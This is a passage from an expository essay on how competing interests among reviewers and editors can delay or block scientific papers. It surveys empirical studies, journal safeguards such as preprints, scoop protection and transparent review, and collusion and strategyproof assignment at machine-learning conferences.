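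The journal's median time to acceptance was 19 days shorter for papers by an editor's former co-authors than for other papers. Sarigöl and colleagues' basic statistical model implies a typical wait of about 106 days for most authors and 89 for former co-authors. Editors may work with unusually good scientists, whose papers need less revision, but the gap remained after the researchers allowed for how many citations and downloads each paper later received.

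Sarigöl and colleagues found a larger gap when two editors had handled each other's papers. In 330 cases, an editor handled a paper by someone who had earlier accepted one of that editor's own. The journal accepted these papers 24 days sooner than other papers with an editor among their authors. The faster the first editor had been, the faster the second tended to be. This could be an exchange of favours, but the researchers say proving that would take more direct evidence. The same pattern would appear if both editors worked in a specialism where everyone reviews quickly.

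A second analysis of the same journal, *Quantifying the distribution of editorial power and manuscript decision bias* (2017), estimated that acceptance came about 10 days sooner when an author and editor had dealt with each other before. It also found faster acceptance for first-time authors who cited the editor's work more, whereas Sarigöl and colleagues found no significant benefit from citing the editor.

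Both studies measure delay directly, but they compare friends' papers with all others, which come overwhelmingly from strangers. If slow handling by rivals caused the whole 19-day gap, and rivals handled one in fifty of the other papers, each paper they handled would have had to wait about 950 days longer than the rest. Nearly all of the gap must therefore come from friends' papers moving faster than strangers'.

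To infer from faster handling of friends' papers that editors delay rivals' papers, we must assume that an editor who would do a favour would also do harm. Some would, but delaying a competitor's paper feels like misconduct, while chasing a late reviewer for a friend hardly does. The editor may also be quick for a blameless reason, such as knowing exactly whom to ask for a review. And these studies concern the editor, who controls the whole process, whereas the usual accusation concerns a reviewer, who controls only one report.

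The studies show that a paper's speed depends partly on who handles it, and that a rule against handling collaborators' papers did not stop editors from doing so. Such rules are common. *Editors handle their collaborators’ submissions despite explicit policies* (2023) compared six publishers and found that all except Frontiers explicitly told editors to step aside when the paper came from a recent collaborator, though the publishers defined a recent collaboration differently.

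Unequal waits can also arise when nobody has a stake in the result. Argilés-Bosch, Kasperskaya and colleagues (2025) examined three leading accounting journals from 2015 to 2020 and found that acceptance took significantly longer when the editor and the corresponding author were different genders. They attribute this to people's preference for others like themselves.

### Places for an editor's colleagues

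Economists have asked whether editors favour people they know by publishing more of their work, but this research does not directly measure speed. Brogaard, Engelberg and Parsons (2014), in *Networks and productivity*, studied more than 50,000 articles in 30 economics and finance journals. They compared how often a university's staff published in a journal while a colleague edited it with how often they did so in other years.

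The comparison is informative because editors change. In their 2012 draft, Brogaard and colleagues give the example of Drew Fudenberg, a Harvard economist who became an editor of *Econometrica* in 1996. They allowed two years for review and publication, so they counted Harvard's papers there from 1998 as part of his tenure. They also accounted for changes in the university's general output and in the number of papers the journal published, and for any lasting affinity between the university and the journal.

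On average, an editor's department colleagues published about twice as many papers in the journal during the editor's tenure. The number fell sharply when the editor left, while their output in other journals stayed fairly flat throughout. If the editor's presence had made the department more productive overall, its members should have published more in other journals too.

The additional papers were apparently good, even though this looks like nepotism. According to the draft, they received roughly 10 to 20 percent more citations than comparable papers in the same journal and year. Brogaard and colleagues concluded that editors knew their colleagues' work well enough to spot good papers that a stranger would have considered too risky.

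*Network effects or rent extraction* (2022) disputes this, using data from 106 economics journals between 1990 and 2011. It found that editorial board members had themselves written or co-written 73 percent of the additional papers, which suggests that much of the supposed help for colleagues was board members publishing their own work. Some of that work appears to have been weaker, since board members' single-author papers received significantly fewer citations when they appeared in a journal whose board the author sat on. The study found no evidence that board members discovered good papers by colleagues that would otherwise have gone unpublished.

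*Clubs and Networks in Economics*, by Carrell, Figlio and Lusher, examined the decisions of editors and reviewers at the *Journal of Human Resources*, because published articles alone can't show how an editor treated rejected papers. Authors who had attended the same doctoral programme as the editor, or had once been the editor's colleagues, were significantly less likely to be rejected without review. Reviewers also gave better reports to former colleagues and people from their own doctoral programme. There was some evidence that published papers by authors with closer ties to the editor received fewer citations, which again counts against the kinder interpretation that editors favour these authors because their papers are better.

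Favouritism can still delay other people's papers, because journals have limited space. The average journal in Brogaard and colleagues' sample published about 47 articles a year, and about 7 percent of articles had an author who worked with the editor. If half of those would have been published anyway, the other half displaced one or two other papers a year. Their authors then had to start again at another journal, which could easily have delayed publication by months. But the displaced papers were whichever ones were next in line for acceptance, so favouritism would be a very unreliable way for an editor to stop a particular competitor.

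### When a leading scientist dies

Unlike the studies above, *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) examines who benefits when a powerful person is removed from a field. It tests the physicist Max Planck's remark that new truths win because their opponents eventually die, using the deaths of 452 eminent life scientists between 1975 and 2003. All were still active in research, and their median age at death was 61.

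To define each scientist's subfields narrowly, the researchers started with every paper from the last five years of the scientist's life that listed him or her as last author, the position laboratory heads usually occupy in biology. They then found other papers on the same subject with an algorithm from PubMed, the American database of medical literature. The algorithm compares titles, abstracts and subject keywords but does not use citation or collaboration links. This produced 3,076 subfields, which the researchers compared with 31,142 similar ones whose leading scientist was still alive. Any general rise or fall in publishing should have affected both groups.

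After a scientist died, their former collaborators published 20.7 percent fewer papers in the subfield, relative to the comparison group. Outsiders, who had not collaborated with the scientist, published 8.6 percent more. After five years, the outsiders' increase fully made up for the collaborators' decline. Outsiders published about 38 percent more papers that ranked among the most cited 1 percent, while the number of rarely cited papers they published hardly changed.

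Azoulay and colleagues found that few of the 452 dead scientists had been in a position to keep rivals out by controlling grants or journals. In the five years before their deaths, only three had sat on the panels that judge grant applications to the NIH, and another three had been journal editors. Leaving these six out hardly changed the results, so formal control over grants or journals cannot explain them.

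The check does not cover ordinary reviewing. A famous scientist who edits no journal may still review many manuscripts a year, and no public list shows which ones. However, two other findings make it unlikely that anonymous reviews were the main obstacle. The outsiders' output rose gradually over several years, but if a hostile reviewer had been blocking finished papers, they should have started to appear fairly soon after the death. The newcomers also came mostly from other fields. Established competitors in the subfield, whose results a jealous reviewer would have had most reason to hold back, did not drive the increase.

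Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders did not want to challenge a dominant figure. The increase supports this, since it was about 13 percent where the dead scientist's citations were above the group's median but only about 4 percent where they were below it. Outsiders may have expected unfair reviews, a lack of interest or just a difficult argument. The study measures who enters a field, not delay or favouritism, and a count of published papers cannot distinguish a paper that reviewers rejected from one that nobody wrote.

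The dead scientist's former collaborators may have continued to control entry to the field. Azoulay and colleagues compared the subfields of the more eminent half of the scientists by how much power these collaborators held. They had no complete lists of editors, so they counted the editorials each person had written instead.

| Power of former collaborators | Change in outsiders' papers where it was lower | Change where it was higher |
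|---|---|---|
| Editorials written | +16% | +9% |
| Membership of NIH grant panels | +14% | −7% |
| Share of the subfield's NIH funding | +19% | +9% |

All three differences are in the same direction, but the one for editorials is small enough to be due to chance. The difference for grant panels is larger, though the higher-power group contains fewer than a tenth of the subfields. Azoulay and colleagues treat these figures as correlations, since fields with well-placed insiders may differ in other ways. They suggest that former collaborators may keep newcomers out either by defending the dead scientist's ideas or simply by holding so much of the subfield's funding.

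### What authors suspect

Asking authors what slows reviews may help show how often rivals delay papers. In Nguyen and colleagues' survey, 71 percent of respondents said that reviewer fatigue, such as lack of time, greatly slowed reviews, and 51 percent said the same of editor fatigue. More than half held reviewers responsible for how long a review took, and a third blamed editors.

Fatigue came top of the eleven influences on review speed that respondents could rate. The list included a paper's length and the journal's prestige, but not a reviewer's competing interest. Rivalry came up only when people wrote in their own words about the consequences of slow review. About 5 percent of those responses raised competition among research groups, and some mentioned scooping or the conduct of certain reviewers and editors. That figure does not measure the share of authors whose papers a rival had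 delayed, still less the share of papers. People who had met an obstructive reviewer may not have thought to mention it, and some who mentioned competition may only have feared it.

Authors also have to guess at reviewers' motives, usually without knowing who wrote the report. Helena Wachslicht-Rodbard could connect her hostile reviewer with a competing study in 1979 only because the rival manuscript happened to reach her own laboratory. Without such luck, an author may mistake an overworked reviewer's delay for a competitor's obstruction, or the reverse.

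Even accurate answers would need careful interpretation, because an active scientist has many chances to meet an obstructive reviewer. If rivals delayed one paper in a hundred, a researcher with 100 papers would expect about one such delay in a career. The stem-cell scientists who complained in 2009 that they had all met obstructive reviews "on occasion" could have been right even if nearly all reviews in their field were fair.

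### A rough ceiling on frequency

The races that Hill and Stein found in the Protein Data Bank give a better idea of how many rivals there are, at least in structural biology. A reviewer who solved the same structure as the authors and delayed their paper long enough to publish first would usually appear in the data as the winner of a race, although Hill and Stein were not looking for obstruction.

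The 1,611 races involved 3,279 projects, so 1,668 projects did not come first. Even if a reviewer on the winning team had obstructed every one of them, at most about 2.5 percent of the 67,297 projects in the period would have lost priority this way. The true share must be far smaller, since two teams can finish close together without either having seen the other's manuscript.

Hill and Stein also found the outcomes of these races hard to predict, with teams from highly ranked universities sometimes losing to teams from lower-ranked ones. Prominent laboratories should win consistently if they routinely used their reviewing to hold back obscure ones. This is only weak evidence of fairness, because a few obstructive reviewers would barely change the pattern.

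The ceiling covers only one kind of harm and excludes papers that a reviewer delayed without publishing first, teams that gave up before depositing a structure, and reviewers who opposed a result because it contradicted their theory. It may also be wrong for other fields, where two papers can compete without reporting the same finding.

A direct estimate of how often rivals delay papers would require a journal's confidential list of reviewers, the dates of their reports and a record of what they were working on at the time. The *Journal of Human Resources* study shows that researchers can obtain reviewer lists, although Carrell and colleagues used theirs to look for old connections, not competing papers. In structural biology, the Protein Data Bank could supply the record of reviewers' work, because it records when each team deposited its result. A journal could check how often its reviewers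 deposited the same protein as the authors, and whether those reviewers took longer than the paper's other reviewers. Comparing reviewers of the same paper would account for its difficulty. The journal should also check how long they took on unrelated papers, in case scientists who are racing to publish review everything slowly.

### The cost of coming second

The harm from a delay depends mainly on whether somebody else publishes in the meantime. In Hill and Stein's data, scooped projects (those whose rivals published first) were only 2.6 percent less likely to be published. Eventually 85 percent of them were, while the structural biologists Hill and Stein surveyed had expected 67 percent.

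The losing paper usually ends up in a somewhat less prominent journal. The journal's impact factor, a measure of how many citations its recent articles receive, was 0.19 standard deviations lower on average. The losing paper also received 21 percent fewer citations and was 24 percent less likely to be among the most cited tenth of papers from its year.

The average author has a 3 percent chance of being scooped between submission and publication. Being scooped reduces a paper's citations by 21 percent, so the expected loss is about 0.6 percent. An innocent delay that doubled the time at risk might double the expected loss, but only to little more than 1 percent.

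A reviewer who is a few weeks behind the authors on the same result can raise their risk of being scooped from 3 percent to near certainty by holding her report until her own paper is out. Their expected loss then approaches the full 21 percent. Slow review in general has little effect on the average author's citations, but the same delay by a competitor can decide who publishes first.

Delay at this stage is also especially hard to recover from. Hill and Stein found that teams that lost a race after collecting their data but before depositing a finished structure took 1.4 years longer to finish than teams that lost later. They used the time to solve additional structures and write more about what the protein does, and some used the winner's structure to help work out their own. This extra work partly offset the damage from coming second. A team whose paper is already with reviewers has much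 less opportunity to change course, because it usually doesn't know it is in a race.

Losing a race can also affect a scientist's later career. Five years on, losers were about 6 percent less likely than winners to still be depositing structures, but only 2 percent less likely to be publishing in the life and medical sciences at all. Some may have moved to a less crowded subject, which is not necessarily a loss to science. Citations to later work fell by 16 percent for veterans and by about twice as much for novices.

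Slow review can harm researchers even when nobody else publishes the finding. When Nguyen and colleagues surveyed conservation biologists, 55 percent of those who answered the question felt that long reviews affected their careers. One had waited 54 weeks for a first response and could not start a doctorate in the meantime, because the institution admitted only candidates with an accepted article. Another could not cite a key paper in a grant application because an editor had kept it for five months without sending it out for review. A rival who caused either delay would have done the same harm.

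Fear of being scooped also affects papers that nobody delays. In a companion study, Hill and Stein found evidence that competition to publish first leads structural biologists to rush and do lower-quality work. These biologists greatly overestimate both the risk of being scooped and the harm it does, so some of them are probably rushing when they have no rival.

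## Independent review and other safeguards at journals

A person with a competing interest can delay a result only if they also have some power over the paper. A journal can try to give that power to people with no stake in the result. In a small field, it is often easier to let rivals review one another but reduce what they gain from delay.

### What independence requires

Review is independent when the people who assess a result have no competing interest and no interested party can choose, remove or overrule them. Past disputes show how easily this independence is lost. Newton picked his supporters for the committee that judged his claim to the calculus, and Yale first asked Philip Felig to verify his own anorexia study. Felig also helped send the outsider who later uncovered the fraud. A good assessor can make up for a bad method of appointment, but the complainant needs luck to get one.

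Protection from removal matters most for editors. A reviewer does the job once and has little to lose by being honest, but an editor works for a publisher or a society that can replace her. If a society president who can dismiss her has a theory of his own, she may hesitate to publish a paper that argues against it, even if he never sees the manuscript.

Disinterested reviewers are not enough if the editor is a rival, because editors can overrule reviewers. Arnold Relman used this power well when he went ahead with the anorexia paper against Felig's advice, but an editor with a stake could use it to ignore two fair reports.

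The British medical journal *BMJ* faced this problem when its own staff submitted a study of its reviewing policy, *Effect on peer review of telling reviewers that their signed reviews might be posted* (van Rooyen, Delamothe and Evans, 2010). Delamothe was the journal's deputy editor. External advisers did all the reviewing, and nobody on the staff took part in the decision.

### Experts without a stake

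Suppose twelve laboratories in the world can judge a paper on a protein structure. Four have recently worked with the authors and three are trying to solve the same structure, so excluding both groups leaves five. Most journals want two reviewers. About 37 percent of invited reviewers accepted at the 19 journals Forero and colleagues mention, and at that rate five invitations would produce fewer than two reviewers on average.

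Editors often look for reviewers in neighbouring fields. Someone who uses the same method on other proteins can check the measurements but may not know whether the result is new. An editor might therefore also ask a close competitor to review the paper, but trust the competitor's opinion only on technical points.

Authors can also ask a journal not to use particular people as reviewers. EMBO's *A decade of transparent peer review* reports that the journals of EMBO Press, a European life sciences publisher, honour such requests. These requests protect authors from known rivals, but not from a laboratory that has not announced its competing project. Authors can also misuse them to exclude a reviewer who is likely to find a mistake in their paper.

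When two reviewers disagree, an editor can ask a third, but this takes several more weeks. EMBO Press has a quicker method, in which reviewers comment on each other's reports before the editor decides. Bernd Pulverer, its head of scientific publications, called this immensely helpful in EMBO's *Increasing trust in research with transparent peer review* (2022). If one reviewer demands a pointless experiment, another can object, but may instead defer to the first, particularly if the first is better known.

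### Proving the date

A rival who delays a paper to publish first benefits less if the authors can prove they had the result earlier. The Paris Academy of Sciences began accepting sealed packets for this purpose in the eighteenth century. A scientist wrote down a finding, and the Academy dated the packet and kept it closed until someone needed the proof. A researcher can now do much the same by publishing a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file. Changing a single letter of the file changes the code, and nobody can reconstruct the text from it. When she later releases the file, anyone can recompute the code and confirm that the file existed when she published the code.

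Sealed deposits cost almost nothing and are a good defence against a charge of copying. But other scientists learn nothing from them, so depositors rarely get credit for a discovery this way. Newton could use his anagrams of 1676 to prove what he had known, but Leibniz was still the first to publish.

Journals usually print the date they received a paper, so once it is published, the authors have evidence of when they submitted it. But this date covers only the journal that published the paper. The date *PNAS* received Virginijus Šikšnys's gene-editing paper does not show that he had sent it to *Cell* six weeks earlier. If several journals reject a paper, the printed date can be a year later than the first submission. The date also helps only if readers check it, and most people remember which paper they saw first.

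A preprint does more because it both dates the finding and makes it public. Paul Ginsparg, who helped launch arXiv, said that scooping could not happen with preprints in physics, according to EMBO (2021). Physicists accept the date of a posting as a claim to priority. This protection depends more on custom than on the server, and biologists have been slower to adopt the custom. Sara Monaco, managing editor of Review Commons, a service that reviews papers for a group of journals, said in the same article that hesitant authors mainly worried that a preprint would get them scooped.

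Posting a preprint is risky because it shows the result to every competitor, including those who would never have been asked to review it, and a larger laboratory may finish the next experiment first. But withholding the preprint does not hide the result from a reviewer with a rival project, who will see the submitted manuscript anyway and is the person most able to delay it.

### Scoop protection

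Scoop protection, unlike a preprint, can stop an editor from rejecting a paper because someone else has since published the finding in a journal. Marder (2017), in *Scientific Publishing*, writes that the biology journal *eLife* has always offered it, because two groups that publish within weeks or months of each other must have been working at the same time. PLOS Biology made its own practice official in an editorial, *The importance of being second* (2018), which argued that two independent papers support a conclusion better than a costly replication arranged afterwards.

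Journals differ in how they protect papers from being scooped. EMBO Press used to protect a paper from the date it was submitted, but in 2016 it moved the start of protection back to the date the preprint was posted, according to ASAPbio's *The EMBO Journal announces “extended scooping protection” for preprints* (2016). PLOS disregards rival papers and preprints that appear after submission or up to six months before it, according to its page *Complementary Research*. In 2020 Eisen, Akhmanova and colleagues clarified in *Publishing in the time of COVID-19* that *eLife*'s protection also applied when the competing work was a preprint.

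PLOS Biology's *Journal Information* still requires the protected paper to be at least as rigorous as the one that came first, and rules out preliminary studies sent in to hold a place. Marder warned that *eLife*'s reviewers might think less of work that repeated a result from years earlier.

Evidence that scoop protection works is mostly indirect. In Hill and Stein's study of protein races, most of the citation penalty for coming second disappeared once they controlled for the journal in which each paper appeared. Keeping a scooped paper in a good journal should therefore remove much of the penalty, although some of the journal's apparent effect may arise because better papers reach better journals.

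Scoop protection may also discourage obstruction, since a reviewer has less reason to hold up a rival's paper if she knows her own will be safe if it comes second. However, it also helps a dishonest reviewer, because an editor cannot easily tell whether she copied a result from a manuscript and submitted it as independent work. Authors must also know that the protection exists, and a biologist at the Sainsbury Laboratory wrote in *Worried about scooping?* (2022) that surprisingly many colleagues did not.

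### Ten weeks and four months

Suppose a journal asks the head of the second laboratory to review the protein team's paper. The other reviewer reports in week 4 and wants only changes to the text. The rival reports in week 10 and asks for four months of experiments that could not change the conclusion. The editor agrees. The rival sends her own paper to another journal in week 12, and it appears in week 26. The protein team resubmits in week 27, gets a decision four weeks later and could be in print in week 33.

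Without the rival, the team might have spent two weeks on the text and been in print two weeks later, in week 8. She has therefore cost it 25 weeks. The credit depends on which safeguards were in place:

| Safeguard | First public account | The team's journal paper | Who gets credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Rival, week 26 | Editor may reject it in week 31 as no longer new | Mostly the rival |
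| Preprint at submission | Team, week 0 | Editor may still reject it | Team for being first, though the rival may be cited more |
| Scoop protection from submission | Rival, week 26 | Appears in week 33 if the science holds up | Shared, with the rival first by date |
| Both | Team, week 0 | Appears in week 33 if the science holds up | Mostly the team |

The length of the protection can decide the outcome. According to EMBO, the 17 journals that work with Review Commons adopted a common minimum in 2021 of four months from the first posting of the preprint. If the team posted in week 0, this protection would end in about week 17, nine weeks before the rival's paper appeared. A rival who can add four months of experiments can therefore delay the team until the protection has ended. PLOS Biology's six months run from the publication of the first paper, so the team could still submit there until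 about week 52.

Even with both safeguards, the team still loses 25 weeks, which could matter to a student who needs an accepted article. Only the editor can shorten the delay. When Eisen and colleagues wrote, *eLife* normally limited requests for experiments to what authors could reasonably do in two months. Under that rule, the team would have resubmitted in week 19 and published in week 25, a week before the rival. At EMBO Press, authors can see the reports and propose a revision plan before the editor decides, so the team could have argued in week 10 that the experiments were pointless.

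Paying reviewers can also speed up reports. *Duration and quality of the peer review process* cites a study in which payment cut the median time to a first response from 90 days to 70, and the share of responses that took more than six months from 16 percent to 1 percent. Payment should help most with busy reviewers, and would hardly influence someone who delays a report in the hope of claiming the discovery.

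### Stepping aside

The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE) tells reviewers not to review a manuscript very similar to one they are preparing or have under consideration elsewhere, so the rival in the example should have declined the invitation. Horizon JHSSR's *Peer-review and Ethics* reprints this guidance. COPE's *Ethical Guidelines for Peer Reviewers* (2025) also forbid reviewers to deliberately prolong a review, either by delaying the report or by requesting unnecessary information.

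The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) sets similar rules in *Conflicts of Interest*. Reviewers must disclose anything that could bias them, step aside if there is potential for bias, and not use unpublished work to further their own interests. The ICMJE also expects editors to withdraw from decisions in which they have a stake. Some journals let readers check whether editors have such a stake. In *A New Year's Wish List for Authors, Reviewers, Readers—and Ourselves* (2009), the editors of *PLoS Medicine* promised to keep publishing their own competing interests.

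These rules would have excluded Felig in 1978 if he had followed them. Their weakness is that reviewers usually have to report their own conflicts. The rules can fail even when anyone could look up the conflict, as when *PLOS ONE* editors handled papers by their own recent co-authors despite the journal's policy.

Editors could make concealment riskier by asking each reviewer whether she is working on the same result, since a false answer would be much easier to punish than silence. Pulverer told EMBO that abuse of review is rarely reported and that journals should raise cases with the reviewer's institution. If a strict rule required rivals to decline, editors would lose some of their best reviewers. A rival who declines has usually read the title and abstract already, so she knows she has competition.

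### Publishing the reports

Editors can publish reviews without naming the reviewers. The stem-cell researchers who complained in 2009 asked for this, and *The EMBO Journal* had already begun doing it for papers submitted from January that year. Its published files contain the reports, the authors' replies, the editor's letters and the dates. If the paper in the example were eventually accepted, anyone could see that the rival took ten weeks and what she asked for.

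Transparent peer review spread slowly. When *Nature Communications* made it optional in 2016, about 60 percent of published authors agreed to it, according to *Transparent peer review at Nature Communications is a clear success* (2016). *Transparent peer review (TPR) now standard for all newly submitted research papers* (2025) explains that *Nature* offered the choice from 2020 and made publication of the reviews automatic for research papers submitted from 16 June 2025. Its reviewers remain anonymous unless they choose otherwise.

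Bravo, Grimaldo and colleagues (2019), in *The effect of publishing peer review reports on referee behavior*, examined five Elsevier journals that tried publishing their reviews, using data on 9,220 submissions and 18,525 reviews from 2010 to 2017. After allowing for wider trends, they found no significant effect on willingness to review, recommendations or speed. The share of invited reviewers who accepted fell from 43.6 percent before the trial to 30.9 percent during it, but acceptance was falling over time anyway, and comparable journals outside the trial saw a similar decline.

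The result is reassuring about the drawbacks of publishing reports but gives little evidence of whether publication deters rivals. Reviewers took 28.2 days on average before the trial and 30.4 during it, so they did not speed up. Yet if only a few reviewers are obstructive, even a strong deterrent would hardly change the average. Pulverer thinks that reviewers take more care when they know that others will read their reports, but he says his journals at EMBO also struggle to quantify this.

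Rejected papers are the main gap, because journals normally publish no review file for them. Since January 2023, *eLife* has closed part of this gap by publishing every preprint it sends to reviewers, along with their reports, instead of accepting or rejecting papers after review. A hostile reviewer can still criticise a paper but can't block its publication. The editors still decide which papers to review, and a refusal at that stage produces no public report. Weak papers that go to review are also published, so readers have to judge them for themselves from the reviews.

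### Signing the reviews

A signed report lets authors recognise a reviewer who is a competitor, which publishing an unsigned report does not. If Felig had had to sign his report on the anorexia paper, Helena Wachslicht-Rodbard would have known at once who wanted it rejected, and he might have declined to review it.

The *BMJ* tested signed reviews in two randomised trials. In the first, *Effect of open peer review on quality of reviews and on reviewers' recommendations* (1999), van Rooyen, Godlee and colleagues chose two reviewers for each of 125 papers. They asked one, picked at random, to reveal their name to the authors, and kept the other anonymous. Editors who did not know which was which scored the reviews from 1 to 5. Named reviewers averaged 3.09 and anonymous ones 3.06, and the two groups did not differ significantly in time spent or recommendations.

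In the second trial, published in 2010, all reviewers signed the reports sent to authors, and half were told, after agreeing to review, that their reports might also appear on the journal's website. Review quality again hardly changed, and no reviewer withdrew after being told. Those who were told spent an average of 182 minutes on their reviews, compared with 157 for the others.

Neither trial tested the safeguard against rivals. The researchers measured how long reviewers spent on their reviews, but not how long authors waited. Their scale could not establish whether a criticism was accurate, so a rival could score well with a thorough, polite and misleading report. The trials show that signing does little harm to the average review at a large medical journal. That is useful to know, but supporters of signing hope for much more.

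Critics say signed reviews put junior scientists at risk. A postdoctoral researcher who finds a serious error in a professor's paper may later need that professor's support for a job or grant. If junior scientists decline to review or soften their criticism, editors will have fewer reviewers to choose from and may rely more heavily on senior rivals.

Good evidence supports part of this. In the 1999 trial, 35 percent of the reviewers asked to be named declined, compared with 23 percent of those promised anonymity. An editor who asked reviewers to be named would therefore have to send about 18 percent more invitations to find the same number. The difference was only just statistically significant, and only nine of the 44 who declined when asked to be named gave opposition to open review as their main reason. In the second trial, 55 percent of those approached refused to take part, but the researchers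 had no ordinary refusal rate to compare this with.

Reviewers in Bravo and colleagues' study could choose whether to sign their published reports, and only 8.1 percent did. Those who signed were noticeably more positive about the papers they reviewed. The researchers suspect that reviewers signed when they had something favorable to say, so voluntary signing would rarely expose a hostile rival.

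Evidence of actual retaliation is scarce. The *BMJ* sent reviewers and authors a "yellow card" for confidentially reporting any harm caused by its policy of signed reviews, and received one report in nearly five years. *Is open peer review the fairest system?*, an article defending the policy, added that only a handful of reviewers a year cited it as their reason for declining to review. But a junior scientist who loses a grant seldom knows why, and is unlikely to report a suspicion she cannot prove. Van Rooyen and colleagues also pointed out that general medicine has a very large pool of reviewers, so feuds are less likely than in a small specialty.

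In small specialties, rivals do most of the reviewing. *The academic impact of Open Science* describes a simulation in which signing made review worse when reviewers competed and cared strongly about status, though its creators called the results abstract and highly hypothetical. Experiments have found no such harm, and a randomised trial at a psychiatry journal found that signed reviews were better. Elizabeth Wager, a former chair of COPE, has said that she feels differently about signing a critical review when she knows the author. For a small field, publishing anonymous reports looks safer. Without signatures, rivals are harder to identify, but journals keep the junior reviewers who might replace them. In Bravo and colleagues' study, reviewers who had neither a professorship nor a doctorate became more willing to review when their reports would be published.

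### Hiding the authors' names

Some journals also hide the authors' names from the reviewers. This could protect someone like Waterston, an unknown engineer writing from Bombay, from a referee who distrusts outsiders. It does much less against a rival, who objects to the result no matter who found it. In a small field, she can probably guess the authors from the methods and references, and she can look them up if they have posted a preprint. Authors may therefore have to choose between staying anonymous and having a preprint's public date, and in a race for priority the date matters more. The evidence that hiding names improves reviews is also weak. Van Rooyen and colleagues note that an early randomised trial found an improvement but two larger ones did not confirm it.

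### Changing the editor and going over the editor's head

None of these measures protects authors well from an editor with a competing interest, because the editor chooses the reviewers and interprets their reports. A fixed term at least limits how long one person can favour a school of thought. The economics journals described earlier give some reason to expect a benefit, since the advantage of an editor's university colleagues shrank when the editor left. However, a term of several years does not help an author whose paper is waiting now, and a close ally may succeed the departing editor. Frequent changes also mean that journals lose editors who have learned which reviewers are slow or unfair.

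Journals often send an author's appeal back to the editor who made the decision. This can correct a misunderstanding, but it doesn't remove a competing interest. It would be better to send the whole file, including the reviewers' names and dates, to someone outside the journal who has no stake in the subject and whose ruling the editor must accept. That person could ask a new expert whether the disputed experiments were necessary.

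COPE offers a more limited form of outside scrutiny. It will consider a complaint that a member journal did not follow proper procedures, usually after the author has exhausted the journal's own process. It does not overturn decisions about individual papers, so an author whose complaint is upheld can still be left without a publication. Appeals also take time. In the ten-week example, an appeal lodged in week 10 and settled two months later might spare the team the needless experiments and let it publish before the rival. If the team had waited until the editor rejected the paper in week 31, even a successful appeal would have come after the rival had published.

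## Machine-learning conferences and preprint servers

A journal editor picks the reviewers, can press them for late reports and can publish a paper even after a rival has published. Researchers on AI safety, which studies how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, mostly present their work at machine-learning conferences, post it on arXiv or publish it on internet forums, without it ever reaching a journal editor. Each of these venues has its own gatekeepers.

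Conferences work to a fixed timetable, so a reviewer can't hold up a paper for months by delaying her review. She can still help to get it rejected, and the authors must then wait for the next conference and start again. Large conferences also receive too many papers for anyone to choose reviewers carefully by hand. *A Retrospective on the ICLR 2026 Review Process* reports 19,525 valid submissions and 76,139 reviews by 18,054 reviewers, or about four reviews each. Conferences of this size have to recruit many of their reviewers from the authors, so people who want their own papers accepted judge competing papers.

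### Bidding for papers

Many conferences let reviewers bid before papers are assigned, by marking the submissions they would like to review. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CABAL*, describe how organisers combine these bids with a measure of how closely each paper matches a reviewer's expertise, rule out pairs with a conflict of interest, and then assign the papers. Bids are useful because a reviewer knows better than a computer what she understands. But bidding also lets her ask for a particular paper, which a journal reviewer can rarely do.

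A reviewer who seeks out a rival's paper in order to get it rejected is torpedo reviewing. Her bid to review it looks normal because she works on the same subject and is qualified to judge it. Members of a collusion ring bid on one another's papers and give them high scores. Even if they mean no harm, somebody outside the ring loses a place because the conference has limited room.

Zhou and colleagues report that AAAI, a large artificial intelligence conference, found evidence of such coordination while reviewing papers for its 2027 meeting. Reviewers seemed to have agreed outside the conference's system to bid to review each other's papers. AAAI responded by banning reciprocal pairs, in which two people review each other's papers, and auditing the remaining cases. It warned offenders that it might reject their papers or ban them for several years. The audits are still needed because the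 ban on pairs doesn't prevent a ring of three, in which Ana reviews Ben's paper, Ben reviews Carla's and Carla reviews Ana's.

To see how much a ring could gain, Zhou and colleagues simulated a conference using 140 real researchers' profiles and 100 invented papers, with a language model playing the reviewers. Reviewers each bid on the 20 eligible papers closest to their expertise, and each paper got three reviewers. In the runs with cheating, either about 18 or about 47 of the 92 reviewers who had also written papers belonged to rings of two or three. The team paired each of these runs with an honest one that had the same papers and people. Ring members got the papers they wanted more than twice as often as they did in the honest runs. They also scored those papers about two points higher on a ten-point scale than honest reviewers did, but the effect on the conference as a whole was modest.

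The simulated conference made it unusually easy for colluding reviewers to get assigned their partners' papers. Its matching formula gave up to one point for expertise and four for the strongest bid, so a strong bid nearly always outweighed expertise. The high scores the colluders gave are even less informative, because the researchers had told them to promote their partners' papers. The attempt to detect the colluders is more useful. Programs that looked for mutual bids had trouble distinguishing colluders from honest specialists, who also bid for one another's papers. Looking only at the strongest bids produced few false accusations but missed much of the cheating.

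Nobody knows how common torpedo reviewing is in practice. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *On Strategyproof Conference Peer Review*, quote John Langford, a machine-learning researcher who in 2008 attributed badly argued rejections to a reviewer concerned "with rejecting a competitor". Langford added that a number of people agreed with him. This is evidence that some authors believed reviewers did this, but authors whose papers are rejected have an obvious reason to believe it.

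### Partitioning

Partitioning removes the reward for a dishonest score by making sure that reviewers never judge papers that compete with their own. Imagine a workshop with two places and four submissions. Ana wrote Paper A and, with Ben, Paper B. Carla wrote Paper C and Dev wrote Paper D. The organisers proceed as follows:

1. They draw a line between each reviewer and every paper in which he or she has a stake. Ana's two lines tie A and B together.
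2. They divide everything into two groups so that no line crosses between them. Ana, Ben and Papers A and B form one group, and Carla, Dev and Papers C and D form the other.
3. They swap the papers, so that Ana and Ben rank C and D while Carla and Dev rank A and B.
4. They give each group a number of places fixed in advance, here one each, and accept the best paper in each group.

Ana can now help decide whether C or D gets in, but neither choice affects her own papers. Carla's only rival for a place is D, which she never sees.

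Xu and colleagues extended this method to conferences where people write several papers and papers have several authors. Their definition of "strategyproof" can be written in one line. Let *f*(*p*, *R*) be the final position of paper *p* when the reviewers hand in the set of rankings *R*. The procedure is strategyproof if

*f*(*p*, *R*) = *f*(*p*, *R*′)

whenever *R* and *R*′ differ only in the ranking from one reviewer who has a stake in *p*. Whatever she writes, her own paper stays where it is.

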